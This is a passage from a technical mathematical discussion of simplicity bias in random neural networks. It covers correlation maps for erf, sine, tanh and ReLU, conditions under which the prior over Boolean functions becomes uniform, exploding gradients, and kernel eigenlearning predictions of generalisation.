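Tanh has slope 1 at zero, which puts its threshold at $\sigma_w = 1$, as Poole and colleagues report. Erf has slope $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, so its threshold is $\sigma_w^2 = \pi/4 \approx 0.785$, or $\sigma_w \approx 0.89$. A weight variance of 4 is well inside the chaotic regime.

Below the threshold, the network shrinks every input toward zero. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) identifies $\sigma_b = 0$ as the case in which the variance vanishes in the ordered regime. The correlations do not go to 1 in this case, because the shrinking sums fall where the activation is nearly linear, and later layers leave the correlations almost unchanged. Thresholding removes the scale of the output, so the resulting Boolean function is close to a weighted vote of the input bits, much as in a perceptron.

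### Erf, sine and ReLU on two neighbouring inputs

On seven bits, the hardest inputs to separate are two that differ in one bit, with an overlap of $5/7 \approx 0.71$. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the outputs on two inputs with overlap $c$ have the correlation

$$\text{erf:}\quad \frac{\arcsin\dfrac{\sigma_w^2\,c}{\sigma_w^2+1/2}}{\arcsin\dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+1/2}}, \qquad \text{sine:}\quad \frac{\sinh(\sigma_w^2\,c)}{\sinh(\sigma_w^2)},$$

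$$\text{ReLU:}\quad \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big].$$

The sine formula follows from $\sin u \sin u' = \tfrac12[\cos(u-u') - \cos(u+u')]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\cos z] = e^{-v/2}$, where $z$ is a normal variable with mean zero and variance $v$. Mingard and colleagues used the ReLU formula in their 2019 proof that depth makes the tables more lopsided. For deeper networks, one repeats the recursion with the new variance and covariance.

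| Network without bias terms | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf, $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| erf or tanh, $\sigma_w^2 \to \infty$ | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.009 |
| sine, $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| sine, $\sigma_w^2 = 16$ | 0.01 | 0.00006 | about 0 |
| ReLU, any $\sigma_w^2$ | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Larger weights reduce the correlation in an erf network only up to a point. Once the weights are huge, nearly every unit saturates, and both erf and tanh output roughly −1 or +1. The formula then reaches its limit, $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c$, which gives 0.51 for $c = 5/7$. The series for this limit begins with $\frac{2}{\pi}c$, so the linear term, which preserves correlation best, always has about 64% of the sum of the coefficients. Only depth can remove the correlation that this term preserves, because each layer multiplies a small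 correlation by about 0.64. Even with infinite weight variance, an erf network needs about ten hidden layers to reach the correlation that a sine network with $\sigma_w^2 = 16$ reaches in one.

Sine has no such limit because it never saturates. A larger weight makes a sine unit oscillate more often between one input and the next. In the series for $\sinh(16c)/\sinh(16)$, most of the weight lies on powers near 16, and a correlation of 0.71 raised to such a power is close to zero. The spectrum confirms this. On seven bits, the eigenvalues of the one-layer sine kernel satisfy

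$$\frac{\mu_{k+2}}{\mu_k} = \tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{7}\Big) \qquad (k \text{ odd}),$$

so at $\sigma_w^2 = 16$ each odd-degree eigenvalue is 96% of the one before it. A single hidden layer thus comes about as close to a flat spectrum as 32 layers of erf with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$.

A theorem by Poole and colleagues is relevant to the same difference for continuous inputs. They send a closed curve, such as a circle, through a network and measure the length of its image. If the network has one hidden layer and its activation is bounded and never decreases, the length, scaled for the number of units, can grow at most as the square root of that number, however large the weights are. Each unit in a single tanh layer can rise and fall only as often as its weighted sum does, and around a circle the sum rises once and falls once. The theorem does not cover sine, because a sine unit can rise and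 fall many times while its sum rises once. In a deep chaotic network, the length grows exponentially with depth.

ReLU behaves differently for two reasons. First, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so $\sigma_w$ cancels from the correlation, and a ReLU network without bias terms has the same normalised kernel at every weight variance. Second, ReLU's outputs are never negative, which gives all inputs a common positive part. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ after the first hidden layer. The slope of the ReLU map is $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$, which reaches 1 only at $c = 1$ and is smaller everywhere else. The map therefore lies above the diagonal, and depth slowly drives all correlations toward 1.

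Mingard and colleagues showed in 2019 that the correlations also rise in ReLU networks with bias terms, once there are enough layers. If $\sigma_w^2$ is below 2, the variance settles at $\sigma_b^2/(1-\sigma_w^2/2)$, and all inputs converge. At 2 or above, the variance grows without limit, and the bias terms lose their influence. This is why the prior showed almost no change across weight variances in the 2018 sampling experiments on ReLU networks.

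### A proof that the prior becomes uniform

The correlation map also gives a limit in which the simplicity bias disappears completely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove this for tanh in four steps, in an appendix to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper. They assume a fully connected network in the chaotic regime, with normally distributed parameters, one output and infinitely wide hidden layers, and they keep the variance of the biases fixed.

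1. Infinite width makes the network a Gaussian process, with a covariance matrix $K$ for the outputs on any $m$ inputs.
2. As the depth goes to infinity, the variance of each output tends to $q^*$, and the correlation between any two outputs tends to $c^*$.
3. As $\sigma_w$ then goes to infinity, $c^*$ tends to 0, so $K$ becomes $q^*$ times the identity matrix.
4. The probability density of the outputs $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 y^{T}K^{-1}y)$. With a diagonal $K$ this splits into a separate factor for each input. The outputs are then independent, as with an exactly flat spectrum, and $P(f) = 2^{-m}$ for every function $f$.

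Under these assumptions, neither depth nor weight variance alone removes the simplicity bias. Infinite depth with finite weight variance leaves a correlation of $c^*$, which is above zero whenever there are bias terms and is roughly $2.75\,\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$ for large weights. Infinite weight variance at a fixed depth leaves the values in the second row of the table. The argument needs normally distributed outputs, so the width must go to infinity first, and it gives no result for a network of fixed width that grows deeper. Mingard and colleagues add that nobody has yet calculated how fast the simplicity bias disappears as a network moves into the chaotic regime.

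### All functions or only the odd ones

Yang and Salman found a uniform distribution over odd functions, whereas the 2023 proof gives one over all functions. Both results are correct for their own settings, which differ in how the inputs are coded and in the bias terms.

On inputs of ±1, the restriction to odd functions appears in the correlation map as a second fixed point at −1. Opposite inputs start with a correlation of −1 and keep it, while all other pairs of different inputs become uncorrelated. Mingard and colleagues used this behaviour to explain Yang and Salman's result in an appendix to their 2019 paper.

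This fixed point is unstable, and any bias variance above zero moves opposite inputs off it. Their correlation then drifts toward $c^*$, as it does for every other pair, but this can take many layers. The 2023 appendix gives $\sigma_w = 2.5$ and $\sigma_b = 0.0005$ as an example of a chaotic setting. With these values, $\chi_1$ is about 1.6 and opposite inputs need roughly 30 layers to lose most of their anticorrelation, so a ten-layer tanh network would still compute almost only odd functions on ±1 inputs.

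The 2023 paper uses inputs of 0 and 1, so no two inputs are opposite. If the network has no bias terms, though, the all-zero input produces a sum of zero in every layer. Its output after thresholding is therefore always 0, while the other 127 outputs are unrestricted.

| Seven-bit inputs | No bias terms | Fixed $\sigma_b > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | uniform over the $2^{64}$ odd functions | uniform over all $2^{128}$ functions |
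| 0 and 1 | uniform over the $2^{127}$ functions with output 0 on the all-zero input | uniform over all $2^{128}$ functions |

Without bias terms, infinite depth is enough to reach these limits at any weight variance above the threshold. With bias terms, the weight variance must also go to infinity, and for ±1 inputs the order of the limits matters. If the depth goes to infinity first, the correlation between opposite inputs moves away from −1 and the prior becomes uniform over all functions. If the weight variance goes to infinity first, the bias terms become negligible at every finite depth, so the correlation stays at −1 and the prior becomes uniform over the odd functions only.

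### The 2019 tanh experiment

The theory predicts that depth has opposite effects in the chaotic and ordered regimes. Mingard and colleagues tested this in 2019 by sampling random tanh networks on inputs in $\{\pm1\}^7$ and plotting the probability of each Boolean function against its rank. They used $\sigma_b = 0$ for the chaotic networks and $\sigma_b = 10$ for the ordered ones. As they added layers, the bias weakened in the chaotic networks but remained in the ordered ones, where trivial functions gained probability. They concluded that a tanh network's prior degenerates with depth in both regimes, becoming either unbiased or too biased.

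The result agrees with the correlation map, but the ordered setting is extreme. With $\sigma_b = 10$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, even opposite inputs have a correlation of 0.98 after the first set of weights, so the network can compute little other than nearly constant functions. The comparison also changes the regime through the bias terms instead of the weights. It supports the explanation of Yang and Salman's result but does not measure how the prior changes as $\sigma_w$ grows.

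### Exploding gradients and the limits of training

The stretching that removes the simplicity bias also makes a network harder to train. Training uses gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A small change to a weight in an early layer slightly disturbs the signal, and in the chaotic regime every later layer enlarges the disturbance. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) derive that the mean squared gradient grows by the factor $\chi_1$ with each step back from the output, if all layers have the same width. Gradients therefore explode with depth in the chaotic regime and vanish in the ordered one. Random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, evaluated on MNIST, showed this exponential growth and decay over many orders of magnitude.

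For erf with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, the squared gradient grows by a factor of 1.53 per layer, or almost a millionfold over 32 layers. For tanh with $\sigma_w = 8$, the factor is about 4.5, so the squared gradient grows about a millionfold in only ten layers. ReLU gradients can explode too, by a factor of $\sigma_w^2/2$ per layer, but the outputs grow at the same rate, so two inputs do not become less correlated.

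Exploding gradients are only part of the difficulty. Schoenholz and colleagues show that the correlation approaches its final value as $e^{-l/\xi_c}$, where the depth scale $\xi_c$ is a number of layers given by

$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln C'(c^*)}.$$

In a deep chaotic network, the gradients for two different inputs become less alike over the same depth scale, $\xi_c$, so a training step computed from one example is of little use for another. At the transition between the regimes $\xi_c$ becomes infinite, and very deep networks can be trained only near that point. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ could be trained up to a depth of about $6\,\xi_c$.

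They used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to separate the two difficulties. Near the transition, dropout leaves gradient sizes stable but destroys the correlations. Switching off just 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers, and $\xi_c$ predicted this limit. The loss of correlation can therefore prevent training even when the gradients are a reasonable size.

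This creates a conflict between flattening the spectrum and keeping the network trainable, because the ratio of depth to $\xi_c$ determines both. For erf with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and no bias terms, $\xi_c$ is about 6 layers, so the rule would allow about 36 layers, just above the 32 at which Yang and Salman found an almost flat spectrum. With infinite weight variance, $\xi_c$ falls to 2.2 layers and the limit to about 13. If the rule carries over to Boolean functions, on which Schoenholz and colleagues did not test it, a trainable network can come close to a uniform prior, but only within a narrow range of depths.

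## How close to uniform does the prior become in networks one can build?

The proof that the prior becomes uniform requires infinite width, depth and weight variance. Short of these limits, the outputs on different inputs remain slightly correlated, and the effect compounds because a Boolean function on seven bits consists of 128 outputs. A correlation of 0.01 hardly changes the spectrum but makes a constant function about $7 \times 10^{12}$ times as likely as under a uniform prior. In the finite tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled at $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still an estimated $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, although nearly every function in the sample was complex.

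### What a sample without repeats can show

Yang and Salman found no repeated function among 10,000 two-layer erf networks, which form about $5 \times 10^7$ pairs. If the prior were uniform over only a billion functions and gave the other $3 \times 10^{38}$ zero probability, the expected number of matching pairs would be 0.05, and about 95% of such samples would contain no repeat. At 95% confidence, the result excludes only priors at least as concentrated as a uniform distribution over 17 million functions.

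Larger samples help slowly, because the smallest number of functions consistent with a repeat-free sample grows with the square of the number of draws. Even with $10^8$ draws, a prior confined to $10^{17}$ functions would usually produce no repeat. A sample can therefore refute uniformity, but counting individual functions can never establish it on seven bits, because a typical function would appear only about once in $10^{38}$ draws.

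### One correlation shared by 128 outputs

A simple case shows how much bias a sample can miss. Suppose that the outputs on all 128 inputs are jointly normal with variance 1 and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. Each output can then be written as

$$y_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal number common to all the inputs and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. Once $z$ is fixed, the outputs are independent, and each is positive with probability $F\big(z\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}\big)$, where $F$ is the normal distribution function. The probability of the all-ones table is therefore

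$$P(\text{all ones}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\; F\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^{128} dz.$$

By symmetry the all-zeros table has the same probability.

At $\rho = 0.1$ the square root is exactly $1/3$. The integrand peaks near $z = 4.85$, because larger values of $z$ are rarer and smaller ones make it less likely that all 128 outputs are positive. At the peak, the normal density is $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and $F(1.62)^{128}$ is $9.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The peak has a height of $2.9 \times 10^{-9}$ and an effective width of about 1.3, so the integral is $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$. This is $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ times the probability under a uniform prior, $2^{-128} = 2.9 \times 10^{-39}$.

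All products of bits except the constant have the same eigenvalue under this kernel, and the constant accounts for a fraction $\rho + (1-\rho)/128$ of the variance.

| $\rho$ | Probability of the all-ones table | Multiple of the uniform value | Fractional variance at degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1/129$ | $3 \times 10^{36}$ | 50% |
| 0.1 | $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 10.7% |
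| 0.05 | $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | $2.2 \times 10^{-26}$ | $7 \times 10^{12}$ | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | $3.5 \times 10^{-37}$ | 120 | 0.88% |
| 0.0001 | $4.9 \times 10^{-39}$ | 1.7 | 0.79% |
| 0 | $2.9 \times 10^{-39}$ | 1 | 0.78% |

At $\rho = 0.001$ the largest eigenvalue is only 13% above the others, yet a constant table is 120 times as likely as under a uniform prior. The two figures differ so much because the eigenvalues describe correlations between pairs of outputs, while $P(f)$ is the joint probability of all 128. A small correlation raises the chance that two given outputs agree by a factor of about $1 + 2\rho/\pi$. In a constant table all 8,128 pairs agree, so for very small $\rho$ the factors multiply to roughly $e^{5200\rho}$. The correlation must be below about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the probability of a constant table to be within 10% of its uniform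 value.

A few dozen draws would reveal a bias of this kind if the functions were grouped by the number of ones in their tables. That number has a standard deviation of 17 at $\rho = 0.1$, compared with 5.7 under a uniform prior. Looking for repeated functions would be far less effective, because the expected number of matching pairs among $10^8$ draws at $\rho = 0.1$ is about 0.2. The sample would probably contain no repeat, even though the constant tables are $10^{30}$ times as likely as under a uniform prior.

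### When the correlations are equal

Correlations become equal in a very wide, deep tanh or erf network in the chaotic regime, if it has bias terms and receives inputs of 0 and 1. All pairs of different inputs then approach the correlation $c^*$ from the previous section, so $\rho = c^*$. The assumption of equal correlations fails in shallow networks, where similar inputs keep a higher correlation than dissimilar ones, and in networks without bias terms on inputs of ±1, where only odd functions are possible.

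With equal correlations, $P(f)$ depends only on the number of ones in the table. The alternating table 010101… has a short description, yet it has the same probability as an irregular table with 64 ones. At $\rho = 0.1$, both are about a third as probable as under a uniform prior. The simplicity bias that remains in this limit is a preference for tables with mostly zeros or mostly ones, which makes constant functions far more probable than under a uniform prior.

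At infinite width, the prior given by Yang and Salman's 32-layer erf kernel, which has no bias terms, is close to uniform over the odd functions. The kernel's degree-1 eigenvalue is about 5% larger than the others, so the most favoured functions are those that copy or negate a single input bit. By a similar pair-by-pair estimate, these are about 2.4 times as likely as under a uniform prior over the odd functions, and the least favoured functions are about 0.9 times as likely.

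### The measured priors of tanh networks

The most direct measurements on networks of realistic size come from a 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues. They used tanh networks with 10 layers of 40 units and inputs of 0 and 1, and drew $10^8$ sets of parameters at each setting of $\sigma_w$ between 1 and 8. At $\sigma_w = 1$, the curve of probability against rank is close to Zipf's law and to the curve for a ReLU network. The curve flattens as $\sigma_w$ grows, and at $\sigma_w = 4$ or 8 every function in the sample appeared exactly once. The observed frequency of each function is then $10^{-8}$, which reflects the sample size and is almost no evidence of the function's actual probability.

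They therefore also grouped functions by LZ complexity. The prior over complexity,

$$P(K) = \sum_{f:\,K(f)=K} P(f),$$

is the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity $K$. It can be measured even when no single function recurs. At $\sigma_w = 1$ it is nearly flat, so simple and complex functions both turn up regularly. At $\sigma_w = 8$ almost all of the probability lies at high complexity, much as it does for tables filled in by coin flips. Two other measures, the balance of zeros and ones and the length of a Boolean formula, gave the same qualitative contrast between the two settings.

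To estimate $P(f)$ for the functions that the sample missed, they divided $P(K)$ by the number of functions with complexity $K$, which they estimated from $10^8$ random tables. Neither sample reached the simplest functions at $\sigma_w = 8$, so they extended both curves to low complexity with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Only the curve for random tables has a known endpoint, since just the two constant tables have the minimum complexity of 7.

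By this estimate, the simplest functions at $\sigma_w = 8$ have about $10^{25}$ times the mean probability, $2^{-128}$, which is what every function would have under a uniform prior. The preprint calls the approximation "rather crude", and the exponent could be off by several units. Results from a smaller system with five-bit inputs offer some support. It has about 4.3 billion possible functions, so under a uniform prior each would appear on average 0.02 times in $10^8$ draws. The constant functions did appear at $\sigma_w = 8$, and $P(K)$ rose exponentially, as the extrapolation assumes.

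The correlation map gives another check on the estimate of $10^{25}$. In the limit proof, $\sigma_b$ stays fixed while $\sigma_w$ grows, but in these networks $\sigma_b$ grew in proportion to $\sigma_w$. The preprint gives the ratio $\sigma_b/\sigma_w$ as 0.1 in its description of the networks and as 0.2 in the captions to the plots of the prior. At $\sigma_w = 8$, these ratios give a $c^*$ of about 0.036 and 0.13 respectively. With these values, the equal-correlation formula makes a constant table roughly $10^{23}$ or $10^{31}$ times as likely as under a uniform prior, and the estimate lies between the two.

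The lower ratio fits the sample better. With a ratio of 0.2, each constant table would have a probability of about $9 \times 10^{-8}$ and should have appeared about nine times in $10^8$ draws, yet no function appeared twice. Whichever ratio is correct, raising $\sigma_w$ further would not have made the prior uniform, because the correlation levels off at about 0.03 or 0.10 when $\sigma_b$ is tied to $\sigma_w$.

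### Some simplicity bias and enough simplicity bias

A prior can favour each simple function by a factor of $10^{25}$ and still almost never produce one, because there are so few of them. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$ while their number grows roughly as $2^K$, then

$$P(K) \propto 2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is flat, and at any smaller $\alpha$ it rises exponentially.

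For an ideal complexity measure that runs from 0 to 128 bits, a factor of $10^{25}$ in probability between the simplest and the most complex functions corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.65$, since $2^{0.65 \times 128} \approx 10^{25}$. $P(K)$ then grows by 27% with each additional bit, and about half of the probability lies in the top three bits of the range. Functions with a complexity of 64 bits or less together have a probability of about two in ten million, compared with about one half at $\alpha = 1$.

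The LZ scale is not measured in ideal bits, and Mingard and colleagues note that it stretches the differences among very complex strings. The value 0.65 is therefore only illustrative, but the contrast between a flat $P(K)$ and one that rises exponentially does not depend on it.

This explains how a moderate change in the prior can have a large effect. At $\sigma_w = 1$, where Zipf's law roughly holds, the most common function has about $10^{36}$ or $10^{37}$ times the mean probability. Raising $\sigma_w$ to 8 removes about a third of those orders of magnitude. On a plot of $P(f)$ against complexity, both networks look strongly biased toward simplicity, and the preprint describes both that way. But only the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ has enough bias to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

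The $\sigma_w = 8$ network is therefore a test of what happens when the simplicity bias is too weak, rather than absent. Mingard and colleagues found that it makes more errors on simple targets after training. Whether the bias vanishes depends on how it is measured. At $\sigma_w = 8$ it has almost vanished if judged by what a typical draw looks like, but most of it remains if judged by the relative probability of individual functions.

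### Finite width

The calculations with $\rho$ assume normally distributed outputs, which only an infinitely wide network has exactly. Without that assumption, even an exactly flat spectrum does not imply a uniform prior. For example, take the parity of a subset of the seven bits, chosen uniformly at random, and flip the whole table with probability one half. The outputs on any two different inputs agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated and all eight eigenvalues are equal. Yet this procedure can produce only 256 of the $2^{128}$ tables.

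A finite random network is less extreme, but its hidden layers do restrict it. Once they are fixed, the last layer adds a bias to a weighted sum of 40 activations. By Cover's counting theorem for linear classifiers, this can produce at most about one in 54,000 of all the tables on 128 inputs. Different hidden layers allow different tables, so the average over hidden layers could still be uniform, but the kernel can't be used to determine whether it is.

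The correlations also vary from one network to the next. In a layer of 40 units, the correlation between two inputs' representations typically differs from its infinite-width value by about $1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.16$, which is thousands of times the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ that near-uniformity requires in the equal-correlation case. An infinite-width calculation is therefore too imprecise to show that a network of width 40 has a uniform prior. The prior could still be close to uniform, because the deviations have both signs and may largely cancel in the average over networks.

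Width seems to matter much less for coarser questions, such as how complex the learned functions tend to be. Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 64 on Boolean targets and compared them with an approximation to the Gaussian process that used layers of 16,384 units. The learned functions had closely matching distributions of complexity, and Mingard and colleagues concluded that size is not an important factor at this level of description. This supports using the kernel to predict how often a network learns simple or complex functions, but it doesn't show how evenly the probability is spread among functions of a given complexity.

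## What does a flat spectrum predict about learning?

If a wide network's kernel has a flat spectrum, the network can memorise its training set, but the training labels carry no information about other inputs, so its predictions there are guesses. But near the flat limit, the average prediction of many trained networks can be right even where a single network's prediction is still a guess.

### Conditioning a uniform prior

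If all truth tables are equally likely, the ones that fit the training set can be grouped into pairs whose two members differ only in the output at a given unseen input. Exactly half of them have a 1 there, so the probability of a 1 at every unseen input stays at 50%, however simple the target is.

Under a prior that is uniform over the odd functions, each training label also determines the label of the opposite input. With 32 training inputs, no two of them opposite, this determines 32 of the 96 unseen labels. If the target is odd, the expected error on unseen inputs falls to 33%. If the target is even, such as the exclusive-or of two bits, all 32 of those labels are wrong and the expected error rises to 67%.

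A prior can look uniform when sampled and still allow learning. If every pair of outputs has a correlation of 0.1, even $10^8$ draws would probably contain no repeated function. But after 32 training labels that are all 1, the probability that the next label is also 1 is about 84%.

### Kernel regression has a fixed budget

Between a flat spectrum and a steep one, the error depends on the eigenvalues through kernel regression, which predicts

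$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^{T} K^{-1} y.$$

$y$ lists the training labels, $K$ holds the kernel's values between pairs of training inputs, and $k(x)$ holds its values between $x$ and each training input. The expression is the mean of the Gaussian process after conditioning on the labels. It is also the average prediction of infinitely wide networks trained on squared error until they fit the data. Yang and Salman explain that the relevant kernel is the CK if only the last layer is trained and the NTK if all layers are.

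In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) measure success by learnability. For a target $f$ whose mean square is 1 and a learned function $\hat f$, learnability is the average of $f(x)\hat f(x)$ over all inputs and over random training sets. For an eigenfunction, it ranges from 0, when the network has learned nothing, to 1, when it has learned the target completely. They prove that the learnabilities of all the functions in a complete orthogonal basis add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples. The choice of kernel therefore affects only how this total is divided among the functions.

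The share that goes to an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad\text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that}\quad \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i = n.$$

$\kappa$ is a soft threshold that falls as the training set grows. The network learns components with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ and misses those far below it. Unlike the conservation law, this formula is an approximation, because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had earlier reached consistent results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics.

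Simon and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with results from trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The targets included products of bits on the Boolean cube and two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10. The predictions closely matched the results, and in one experiment they remained good down to a width of 20.

### An example with 128 components

With 32 training examples and a flat spectrum, each of the 128 components of a seven-bit function has a learnability of $32/128 = 0.25$. Pure memorisation gives the same value, because the prediction matches the target on the 32 training inputs, a quarter of the total, and is zero on the rest.

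Now give seven components an eigenvalue of 1 and the other 121 an eigenvalue of 0.01. The condition on $\kappa$ becomes

$$\frac{7}{1+\kappa} + \frac{121 \times 0.01}{0.01+\kappa} = 32,$$

which gives $\kappa \approx 0.038$. The seven large components then have a learnability of 0.96 and the others 0.21.

For a target with values ±1, the memorised quarter of the inputs contributes 0.25 to $\mathcal{L}$, so the average of $f\hat f$ over the unseen inputs is $(\mathcal{L}-0.25)/0.75$. The last column comes from the theory's formula for the mean squared error.

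| Kernel and target | Learnability | Average of $f\hat f$ on unseen inputs | Squared error on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, any component | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uneven, one of the 7 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Uneven, one of the 121 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 1.32 |

Flattening the spectrum makes performance much worse on the seven favoured targets and slightly better on the other 121. On those 121, the uneven kernel does worse than a constant prediction of zero because it fits them as combinations of the favoured components. Flattening the spectrum only raises performance on them to the level of memorisation.

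The same calculation applies to Yang and Salman's erf kernels with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and no bias terms. With 32 training inputs, no two of them opposite, and only the last layer trained, memorisation now gives a learnability of 0.5, since each label also determines the label of the opposite input. With two hidden layers, the learnabilities at degrees 1, 3, 5 and 7 are about 0.96, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. With 32 hidden layers, they are all within about 0.01 of 0.5. Adding depth therefore removes the network's ability to learn a single-bit target without giving it any real ability to learn other targets.

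Simon and colleagues show that no kernel of a fully connected network can learn the parity of all the bits much better than a kernel with a flat spectrum. If the number of bits $d$ is odd, Yang and Salman's ordering theorem implies that no odd-degree eigenvalue is smaller than the parity's. The parity's learnability is then at most the average over the $2^{d-1}$ odd-degree components, $n/2^{d-1}$, so the mean squared error is at least $(1-n/2^{d-1})^2$. A kernel whose spectrum is flat over the odd degrees reaches this limit, but it does so by memorising the training examples.

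### Yang and Salman's training experiments

Before this theory existed, Yang and Salman used fractional variance to predict which targets a network would learn well. They tested this on 128-bit inputs, with each target a weighted sum of ten random products of the same degree, from 0 to 3. They trained ReLU networks of width 1,000 with up to ten hidden layers, using 1,000 fresh examples at each of 100,000 steps, and recorded the lowest validation loss during training.

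The loss was generally lower when the fractional variance at the target's degree was higher. The best depth increased with the degree, and adding layers beyond that depth made the loss worse. MNIST and CIFAR10 also had a best depth, at about five hidden layers when all layers were trained and one when only the last was.

Yang and Salman warn that fractional variance is "clearly just a rough indicator". Its relation to the loss changed with the target's degree and with whether they trained only the last layer or all layers. For erf networks, by this measure, training only the last layer sometimes looked better on targets of degree 1 or higher, but they never saw it do better than training all layers.

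One reason for the mismatch is that a component's learnability depends on its own eigenvalue relative to $\kappa$, not on the total variance of its group. In the example with 128 components, the group of 121 has 95% of the variance under the flat kernel, but each of its components has only the learnability of memorisation. Under the uneven kernel, the group of seven has 85% of the variance, and the network learns those components almost perfectly.

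The loss in these experiments also largely reflects how fast a network learns, which is slightly different from how well it generalises. A network that sees up to $10^8$ fresh examples has little need to extrapolate from a small training set. In the kernel approximation, at the learning rate used in the experiments, each step multiplies the remaining error in a component by $1 - \lambda/\lambda_{\max}$, so the loss depends largely on how fast the network learns that component. The experiments on depth and fractional variance used only ReLU networks, whose spectra are far from flat. They support the general link between eigenvalues and learning, but they do not test what happens when the simplicity bias is gone.

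### The tangent kernel in the chaotic regime

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what happens when all layers of a deep chaotic network train. The NTK obeys the recursion

$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x') = K^{l+1}(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')\big]\,\Theta^{l}(x,x'),$$

where $K^l$ is the CK at layer $l$, and $u$ and $u'$ are the jointly normal sums for the two inputs. When $x = x'$, the factor in front of $\Theta^l$ is $\chi_1$, which exceeds 1 in the chaotic regime, so the diagonal of the kernel matrix grows exponentially with depth. For two different inputs the factor tends to the slope of the correlation map at $c^*$, which is below 1, and the entry stays finite. Relative to its diagonal, the kernel matrix approaches the identity, and the spectrum becomes flat.

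This happens even with bias terms, which keep the correlations in the CK at $c^* > 0$. A deep tanh network can therefore have a prior that still strongly favours constant functions while the NTK, which governs its training, is flat. The prior-based account and the NTK then make different predictions about how well the network will learn a constant target.

The average prediction on unseen inputs shrinks with depth $l$ roughly as $(C'(c^*)/\chi_1)^l$, apart from a factor of $l$. For erf with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and no bias terms, the ratio is $0.846/1.53 = 0.55$, so the prediction falls by a factor of $e$ about every 1.7 layers. The correlations in the CK take about 6 layers to fall by the same factor, so training all layers removes generalisation at a much smaller depth than one would expect from the flattening of the prior.

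Schoenholz and colleagues had found that chaotic networks cannot be trained beyond a certain depth. Xiao and colleagues use the NTK to predict that they can, provided that the learning rate falls exponentially with depth to offset the growing gradients. A nearly flat spectrum should make the training set easy to fit, because all components of the labels converge at the same rate. Chaotic networks should then memorise the training set at any depth, but lose their ability to generalise.

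They tested this by training finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR10 images, over a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic regime, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The boundary where generalisation failed followed the predicted depth scale, and infinite-width calculations over the same grid gave matching results.

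### The average prediction and a single network

An average prediction close to zero can still be useful for classification, because thresholding keeps only its sign. If a kernel gives nearby training examples slightly more influence than distant ones, the sign can be correct even when the average prediction is 0.001.

A single trained network adds noise to this average. It starts from a random function $f_0$, and training changes that function only as far as the kernel allows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove that under lazy training, in which the weights barely move, the final function is

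$$f_\infty(x) = \hat f(x) + \big[f_0(x) - \hat f_0(x)\big].$$

Here $\hat f_0$ is what kernel regression would predict if its labels were the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. The bracketed term is the part of the initial function that its values at the training inputs do not determine. With a flat kernel, $\hat f_0$ is zero at every unseen input, so the network keeps its full initial random output there.

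We can calculate how much this matters for Yang and Salman's erf networks. The target is the first of seven input bits, with labels ±1. There are again 32 training inputs, no two of them opposite, and only the last layer is trained. The figures below come from the kernel recursion and the learnability formula, and they cover unseen inputs whose opposites are not in the training set.

| | 2 hidden layers | 32 hidden layers |
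|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, if the true label is 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation left from the initial function | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Correct labels, average of very many networks | nearly 100% | over 99% |
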